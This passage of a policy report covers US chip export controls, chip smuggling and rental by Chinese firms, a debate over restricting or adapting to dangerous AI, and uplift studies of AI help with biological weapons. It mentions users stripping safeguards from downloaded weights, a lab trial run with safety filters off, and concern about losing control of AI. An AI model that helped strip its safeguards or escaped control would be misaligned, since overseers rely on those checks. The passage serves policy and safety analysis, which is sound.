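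Policy on direct sales to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the administration required a licence for the H20. In July it agreed to allow sales again, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published the resulting rule in January. It offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that admit the H200 but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Sellers must have samples tested in the United States, where the chips incur a 25% tariff, and can send China no more than half the volume they sell to American customers.

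The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes the sales, calculates that the H200 exceeds the export-control threshold almost tenfold. By the end of May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that Reuters cites. Some of these chips may not have been delivered.

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting access to advanced chips they can't buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,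 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

As of December 2026, it is unclear how much the rental rule will stop. Chinese companies can still rent chips located in the United States. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for authority over it, so WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's powers.

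### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power at the time, and the top of the range would be more than half.

The researchers made the estimate in two ways. They added up the chips that had left legitimate supply chains according to indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each appeared to sell. The results overlapped, but both depend on guesses. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI based its central guess of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

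Other estimates are broadly similar. For 2024 alone, CNAS estimated that 136,000 chips were smuggled, with a range of 17,000 to 772,000, while Epoch AI estimated 169,000. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

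Enforcement has been thin. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers stationed abroad, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. One went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on Nvidia-powered servers and, according to an indictment, was shown dummies fitted with stickers peeled off the real machines. The government expects to have 20 officers by the end of 2026.

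Mint also reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that smuggled chips supply 22% of China's AI computing power this year and chips rented abroad another 24%. If that is right, nearly half of China's AI computing power comes through channels that American officials failed to police or left open. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply a fifth of the total, but a third of the computing power in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

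### Chinese chips and Chinese models

China has not yet made up the shortage with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and thinks this could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, which supports the controls, reached a similar figure for 2026, even assuming that Huawei would make two million AI chips.

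Critics answer that the restrictions give Chinese companies a guaranteed market and a reason to improve. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese chip production sped up under the controls and that developers began training some models on domestic chips. But Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so the timing alone doesn't show that the controls caused the growth.

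The controls have had a less obvious effect on AI models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the H800 chips that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the first rule. The company put the cost at about $6 million for the final training run alone. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models now score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

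China's sixteen-fold disadvantage in computing power has therefore produced a fairly short delay. Distillation, more efficient training and leaks in the controls explain part of this. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Blackwell chips they could only have rented or smuggled. The short delay is weak evidence that chips don't matter, because Chinese developers went to great trouble to get them. It is also weak evidence that the controls worked, since nobody knows how far behind China would be without them.

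ChinaTalk has modelled the effect of better enforcement. For every tenth of China's rented computing power that the November rule stops, the computing power available for frontier training in China would be set back a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would set it back more than five months. The AI models themselves would probably be delayed less, because developers can still distil other developers' models or steal them.

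### Sales to the Gulf

The diffusion rule would have limited how much computing power the Gulf states could buy. After the rule was withdrawn, the Trump administration encouraged large sales to them, partly to keep them from turning to Chinese suppliers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each allowance exceeded the basic limit that the diffusion rule had set for an entire country.

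These sales don't change China's direct supply if the buyers guard the chips well, but they increase the number of governments that can host very large clusters. A later ruler could use those clusters in ways the US government doesn't like. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

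### Location checks and other controls on the chip

An export licence governs a sale, but the chip may work for years afterwards. Several proposals would let the seller or a government check on it later. The simplest is location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Johor can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds.

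Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to show which country a chip is in. The software is optional for customers. Nvidia opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory and require companies to report diverted chips. Reuters reported in late November 2026 that Congress might include the bill in its annual defence act.

An owner could disconnect a chip, or try to extract its key and use it to answer location checks from somewhere else. If a chip stopped answering, the authorities would at least know where to send an inspector. The checks also don't prevent renting, because a rented chip is where it should be. Nvidia has argued that building remote controls into chips would give hackers a way in. Foreign buyers may also distrust chips with such controls. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20.

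More ambitious designs would make a chip stop working unless someone renewed its licence, or limit how many other chips it could connect to. A chip might also record its work, so that one government could prove to another that it had kept to an agreed limit on AI training. These features would need much more engineering than location checks, and a remote shut-off would be a far more attractive target for attackers.

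### Large clusters and fixed capabilities

People defend chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China and to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Helen Toner separates these aims in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time, such as the largest training runs. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid.

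The difference matters because training requirements keep falling. Take again a capability that first needs 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 3.45 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the developer needs about 145,000 of them for that long. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the time until N chips are enough is

t = ln(145,000 / N) / ln(a)

The table applies this to 760 chips, the limit in the November rule, and to the eight chips in a single server.

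| Yearly fall in the operations needed | H100s needed after three years | Years until 760 are enough | Years until eight are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18,000 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 3-fold | 5,400 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 6-fold | 670 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 20-fold | 18 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

By contrast, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the computing power used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Three more years at that rate would raise the largest training run from 145,000 H100s to the equivalent of about 10 million. This growth makes it easier for a government to see who is training the most advanced models, but to keep the original capability scarce, it has to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land.

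The table also makes the controls look more effective than they are, because a terrorist or criminal can run a published model on a few chips instead of training one. Eight H100s have a combined TPP of about 126,000, roughly 1% of the November limit. American rules also restrict buyers mainly by country, so they don't stop a gang in Rotterdam or Ohio from buying a server legally.

Even against a rival state, limits on training leave many uses of AI unrestricted. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that Chinese factories can use open models to gather valuable industrial data without the best chips.

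Chip controls can still affect when criminals gain a capability. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so delaying the training of those models by some months may also delay when anyone can download them. But BOFIT reports that the chip shortage has pushed Chinese developers towards innovations of their own. If they publish training methods that need fewer chips, the number of chips required will fall faster for everyone, including people the controls were never designed to reach.

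## Restrict access or adapt to it: the dispute of 2024 to 2026

Chip controls can delay the training of a dangerous model, but they do little once anyone can download it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers argued over whether governments should keep trying to limit access or prepare for attackers who have it. The answer depends partly on how AI compares with nuclear, biological and cyber capabilities.

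| | Nuclear | Biological | Cyber | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must a government control? | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Skilled people, samples and DNA orders | Exploits and the people who write them | Weights, and the chips that train them |
| Can outsiders see it? | Large plants yes, small stocks no | Hardly, because vaccine work looks similar | Not until someone attacks | Training clusters yes, copies of weights no |
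| What does another copy cost? | Roughly 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | Little for the microbe, years for the skill | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, plus a few chips to run it |
| What is the smallest organisation that can use it? | A state, so far | One trained insider for a small attack, a state for a large one | One person for disruption, a state for a blackout | One person with suitable hardware |
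| How long did it take to reach further holders? | Four years to the second state, and nine states in eighty years | Five to twenty years for a state to learn weapons work | Four weeks from EternalBlue's publication to WannaCry | About four months from closed models to open-weight ones |
| Can anyone recall it? | Yes, if the holder agrees | Stocks yes, published sequences no | No, but a patch disables it | Rented access yes, published weights no |
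| What defence exists? | Mostly deterrence | Vaccines and drugs, often after long delays | Patches, backups and manual controls | Only defences against whatever the model helps someone do |

The times in the table are not strictly comparable. For example, the nuclear figure is how long the Soviet Union took to build its own bomb, while the cyber figure is how long attackers took to use code that someone else had published.

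A government can deny others a capability only if it can find and control something they need. AI resembles a nuclear programme while a company is training a large model, because the site is enormous and draws as much power as a city. Once the weights are public, AI is more like a software exploit, which anyone can copy unseen. However, nobody can patch a model on someone else's computer, whereas a software maker can patch the flaw that an exploit uses.

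A government can wait longer for evidence of harm if a capability can be recalled. Once a model's weights are public, they can't be recalled, so the evidence comes too late to change the decision to release them. This is partly why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, look for a middle course between open and closed release.

The last row matters most for the argument over adaptation. No single defence works against AI misuse in general, because different threats need different defences, such as software patches against hacking and vaccines against disease. Whether to restrict a model therefore depends on how well people can defend the targets it would help someone attack.

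### Keeping dangerous models from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make what Toner calls an unusually clear case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Because "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, are hard to predict, they would deal with them more by limiting their capabilities than by influencing their intentions.

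They would let a dual-use technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to limit a technology that favours attackers but would cause only local harm.

In their view, attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. A pathogen multiplies while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Flaws in power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years, whereas the Chrome browser gets frequent updates and is much harder to attack.

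Their plan has three parts. Under compute security, governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, watch them through tamper-evident cameras, and confirm that owners had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete.

Information security would protect weights and research ideas from terrorists, and from employees who want to publish them on principle. The paper doesn't propose trying to keep out the most capable states. It argues that this would take years and drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. It rates the publication of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction as a greater danger than their theft by a rival superpower, and therefore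 suggests an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist.

AI security, as they call it, covers models that the public can use. Besides the usual filters and refusals, a developer would add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Virologists could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test these safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

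Each part depends on the others. Users can remove the safeguards from a model once they have downloaded its weights, so AI security fails without information security, and information security fails if any capable developer chooses to publish its weights. Chip controls are a weak substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its test results as evidence that limiting chips would limit rogue actors. But that correlation concerns training, and a terrorist group can download a model that someone else has trained. The correlation can also hold while the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year.

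The plan therefore relies heavily on a ban on publication that China would have to join. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to see the ban as in its own interest, just as the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet collapse. Both governments have reason to fear terrorists, but a company that publishes a model gains users and prestige while the risk falls on the whole world. The two governments would also need a test of virological skill that both trusted.

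### The argument over the nuclear analogy

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the comparison with uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only as long as its members control an input nobody else can get. They argue that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese firms are learning to make them, and better methods reduce the number needed. Export controls also give customers a reason to find substitutes. They conclude that controls delay the spread of AI and that governments should decide how to use that time.

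They also object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so governments could build a nuclear regime largely around weapons, but rules for AI would affect nearly every industry. Even one crude bomb changes a country's standing, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. They would rather govern AI through the kinds of bodies that set standards for aviation, telecommunications and medicines.

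The argument about gradual value is convincing for armies and economies, but less so for misuse. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs a model that can get them past the step where they are stuck. A slightly weaker model may not help them at all, and they may not need a much stronger one. They face a threshold, as a bomb-maker does, but nobody can measure theirs in kilograms of fissile material.

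Hatz defends the analogy in a more limited way. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of the ways they use it don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some scholars borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did from nuclear deterrence for their account of mutual sabotage. Others look for warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even with similar security, rival AI teams would be close behind. Still others cite the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to show that governments have seriously considered drastic ideas, such as international ownership of a key resource.

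The writers Hatz reviewed disagree about inspection. Mauricio Baker argues that governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as they verify nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips and prepared early. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controlling chips, point out that chips give off no detectable radiation and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel.

Hatz is right that a failed comparison can teach something. But she included only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so her review can't show whether another precedent would be a better guide. Software exploits match published weights more closely in several rows of the table, and encryption is a better example of a useful technology that governments tried and failed to contain.

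### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees with much of the case for restriction. She accepts that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But because any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, she expects that restricting access to it indefinitely would become more invasive and less effective each year.

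Toner wants governments to concentrate on the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could teach the operators of power and water systems what to expect, get new defensive tools into common software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. They could also guard against disease by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding outbreak monitoring. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

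Companies can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it arrives, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps a novice. A reliable forecast six months ahead gives defenders as much extra time as a six-month delay, without restricting anyone. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

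### Avoiding, defending against and remedying an attack

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use that time. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restriction works on the first two stages, and adaptation on the rest. They compare this to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The OECD estimates that about 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

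Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to attack the computers that run a regional power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt less likely or stops it early. Governments can agree to help one another trace and prosecute attackers, and utilities can watch for intruders who are still exploring the network. Defence makes an attempt less likely to cause a blackout, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws and by sharing warnings between utilities. Remedies reduce the harm from a blackout that happens anyway. Hospitals can install backup power, and engineers can practise restarting the grid.

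The three kinds of measure multiply together. The expected harm in a year is

attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

If there are ten attempts a year, one in five succeeds and each success causes five days without power, the region can expect ten days of blackout a year. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the chance of success and remedy halves the length of each blackout, the total falls to 5 × 0.1 × 2.5, or 1.25 days, without any of the measures being especially good. This calculation is optimistic if attackers switch to a utility that hasn't patched its systems, because the average chance of success then falls less than one would expect from the spending.

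Remedies also help in other emergencies. A hospital's generator works just as well after a storm as after an attack, so a government can justify some of this spending even if the AI threat never arrives. But cutting harm by seven-eighths is not enough if a single successful attack could kill millions.

Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that their examples are the best available measures. They also give reasons why adaptation may not happen. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with the old ones.

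### Resilience and the cost of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that most nonproliferation measures make AI risks worse in the long run. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as Windows computers around the world once shared flaws that let worms spread. Only those companies' researchers could study the models in depth. A government that relies on restriction may also neglect to protect the places where attacks would happen.

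Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, and they list measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence. They put open model releases in a separate group, because these would promote resilience if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue open releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

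In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions have to keep widening to work. Chip controls don't stop people from downloading models, so a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would next have to restrict open weights. People could still rent capable models, so the government would also need to license those. It might end up controlling what researchers publish and where they travel. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

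They give two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose original version would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

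Both precedents show that governments overreach but can also retreat. A government has to keep widening its restrictions only if it insists on keeping a capability scarce for good. If it accepts some leaks and wants only a delay, it can stop much earlier. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty is a greater risk at present than open models themselves. That may be true of today's models, but it doesn't settle what to do about a more dangerous one.

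Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government handles badly. An executive order that restricts a few companies is much easier. The main weakness of their own proposal is that it depends on a competence they doubt the government has. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, also finds that policy has not kept up with the risk of open models spreading to malicious groups.

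### When the buffer is too short

Adaptation fails if attackers get the capability before the defence is ready. If defenders receive a warning w months before the capability appears, open models take L months to match it, and restrictions add d months, then a defence that takes T months to build leaves people exposed for

T − (w + L + d) months

or not at all if the result is negative. The table below starts with the four-month average lag of open-weight models, then adds two months of early access for defenders, and then a further year's delay in publication. The five years for replacing industrial controls is an illustrative figure.

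| Defence | Time to build | Months exposed with a 4-month buffer | With 6 months | With 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for a browser that updates itself | Under 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccine against a known virus, at the speed of the first Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Replacement of old industrial controls | 60 months | 56 | 54 | 42 |

Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 10% a year while people are exposed. The longest buffer then reduces the total risk from 6% to zero for the vaccine, and from 39% to 31% for the industrial controls. In percentage points, the reduction is slightly larger for the industrial controls, so delay helps even when the defence is slow. But a government that relied on delay there would still face most of the risk, and if it never replaced the controls, the risk would continue indefinitely.

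The vaccine row is also optimistic, because it covers the time to a first authorisation, not the much longer time needed to deliver doses. And scientists can't make a vaccine during the buffer if they don't know which virus an attacker will choose. That favours Toner's more general suggestions, such as drugs that work against many viruses and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine.

Toner admits that her strategy may fail. If AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances." Someone might also find a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Even then, she thinks adaptation would be a better use of effort than a strict limit on access.

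### When one field is harder to defend

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers. For years, programmers have had free tools that find certain flaws far faster than people can, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual input until something breaks. Attackers have had the same tools, but defenders have gained more from them because they have fuller access to their own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more when the target is infrastructure, mainly because its owners are slow to install patches.

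Both views fit the history of cyberattacks, because finding a flaw and installing the fix are separate tasks. Better tools help a browser maker do both, but a hospital may still be unable to update a scanner. By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, and that limiting access to advanced models might help for a time.

Restrictions can also keep good models from defenders, who need them. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Guillaume Princen, an executive at Anthropic, which did not sign, as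 saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Both sides have products to sell, but the companies' argument is sound for software, where a defender can use a model to find and fix the same flaw an attacker would use.

This argument is weaker for biology. A good biology model may help scientists design a drug, but testing and making the drug still take far longer than updating software. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that existing defences, such as limits on dangerous materials, would work just as well against an attacker who uses AI. They are right about the kind of defence needed, but AI may increase how much of it is needed. If checks still stop nine in ten capable attackers but AI raises the number of such attackers from 10 to 100, ten will get through instead of one.

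This supports treating the two fields differently. Defences against a pandemic are slow, so a long delay is worth more in biology. It also does less harm there, because few honest users need the knowledge that developers would withhold, whereas programmers protect their own systems with the same skills that hackers use. Old infrastructure is the hard case, because AI can attack its software and repairs take years.

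*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) suggests protecting vulnerable systems with AI trained to recognise normal activity and react when something unusual happens. Such a monitor could protect a plant whose software can't be patched quickly, but it would have to be accurate enough that operators didn't learn to ignore it.

### When restriction fails all at once

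Narayanan and Kapoor compare restriction to a dam. If a government relies on restriction and neglects other defences, one leak of model weights or one cheaper training method could release the capability into a society that hasn't prepared. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from fixing weak computer systems.

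EternalBlue is the closest precedent. The NSA kept it secret for years, so users of vulnerable computers had no reason to prepare. When the secrecy failed, they had only the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry to do so.

But governments sometimes strengthen defences while restricting access, as the United States did after the anthrax letters. The comparison with a dam also leaves out that publishing a model's weights releases a capability to the whole world in a day. A planned release differs from a leak mainly in that the developer can choose the date and warn defenders. A government that restricts a model can reduce the danger of a leak by setting a date as if the model were going to be released, and asking the owners of likely targets to be ready by then.

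### Short delays and conditional rules

Toner has found that the two sides are often closer than they sound. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, American models protected from Chinese theft, and time for defenders to adapt. Many also expect AI to advance so quickly that restrictions would matter only briefly, and worry at least as much about losing control of AI itself as about terrorists. She mostly accepts those aims, and her argument about misuse doesn't apply to loss of control. But she objects that people who talk publicly about stopping terrorists seem to be asking for permanent and intrusive controls. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues are not among the moderates, because she reads them as wanting to prevent the spread indefinitely.

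If most restrictionists want only a delay, the dispute is largely about how long it should last and how governments should use it. A delay of a year or two is still three to six times the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. Delaying every new model by that much would require far more control than Toner's phrase "precautionary friction" suggests.

Some proposals therefore apply only to models that prove dangerous. Under a plan from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a company or regulator would name a "tripwire" capability in advance, such as giving effective help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would need costly protections only for models that reach it. This spares harmless models but relies on tests that detect the capability before release. The tripwire also has to cover skills that a user could add by retraining the model.

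The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by contrast, calls for more open releases. American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The paper proposes exempting those that agree to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent experts have evaluated the risks. A known schedule would suit Toner's strategy, because a hospital or utility could plan around it. But it would give no warning of models from developers who hadn't joined, including the Chinese companies that the plan is meant to compete with.

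## AI and biological weapons: the evidence of 2023 to 2026

The case for restricting AI models is strongest in biology, but even there it depends on whether the models give attackers something they lacked. Aum Shinrikyo could read the published science but lacked practical skill. A chatbot might have helped with that if it could tell a beginner why a culture had died, but not if it only repeated the published science.

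### How researchers measure uplift

In June 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students with no training in the life sciences asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have learned as much from a search engine.

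An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and access to the internet, but only one gets the AI model. Before they start, the researchers choose the endpoint, the main result they will judge by, so that they can't pick out the most striking number afterwards. Ideally the graders don't know who had the model. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the AI group reach the endpoint, the uplift is twofold, or ten percentage points.

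| Kind of study | What people do | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | Models or people answer questions about laboratory problems | Whether a model has the knowledge | Whether a beginner could ask the right question and act on the answer |
| Laboratory trial | Beginners carry out harmless versions of the work | Whether a model helps people succeed with their hands | Acquiring materials, staying hidden and spreading the agent |
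| Expert red-team exercise | People play the attacker and plan on paper, and specialists grade the plans | Whether a model improves planning, including by experts | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |

### Tests and exercises on paper

The first controlled studies found little evidence that language models help people carry out biological attacks. In January 2024, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND reported an exercise in planning a large biological attack. Teams of three worked for seven weeks, some with a language model and some with the internet alone. Graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically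 significant.

Models then improved quickly on questions that had seemed to require practical experience. In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. This weakened the old assumption that troubleshooting knowledge can't be written down, though the test covered only the knowledge that can be put into questions and answers.

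Beginners can use some of this knowledge in tests that involve no lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so some must have ignored good answers or made them worse.

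When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model and 25% without it. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic ran both trials on its own products, but it has little reason to exaggerate how much they help with such planning, unless it thinks a reputation for powerful models would increase sales.

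### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory, rather than on paper, whether language models help novices do biology. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The participants' only training was in safety and, before random assignment, four hours on how to use language models.

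The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The researchers measured how many people in each group completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI greatly reducing beginners' chances of success or more than doubling them. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about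 a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They used it to estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole three-task sequence, they estimated that AI makes success only about 1.3 times as likely. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step an attacker must complete would therefore overstate the gain, since it gives 2.7 for three steps.

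The participants' behaviour helps explain the gap between the trial and the written tests. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors an expert would have noticed. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a hand technique is easier to learn by watching.

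More than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that specialists had expected them to need a mentor for, which suggests that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than assumed. Nearly everyone failed the other two central tasks. A real attack would be harder than the trial, because the laboratory was already stocked and nobody had to join the steps into one project, hide the work or make anything dangerous. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and an attacker could take longer than eight weeks. No laboratory trial of this size has tested newer models or people with more experience, who could make better use of the advice.

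### Why developers took precautions anyway

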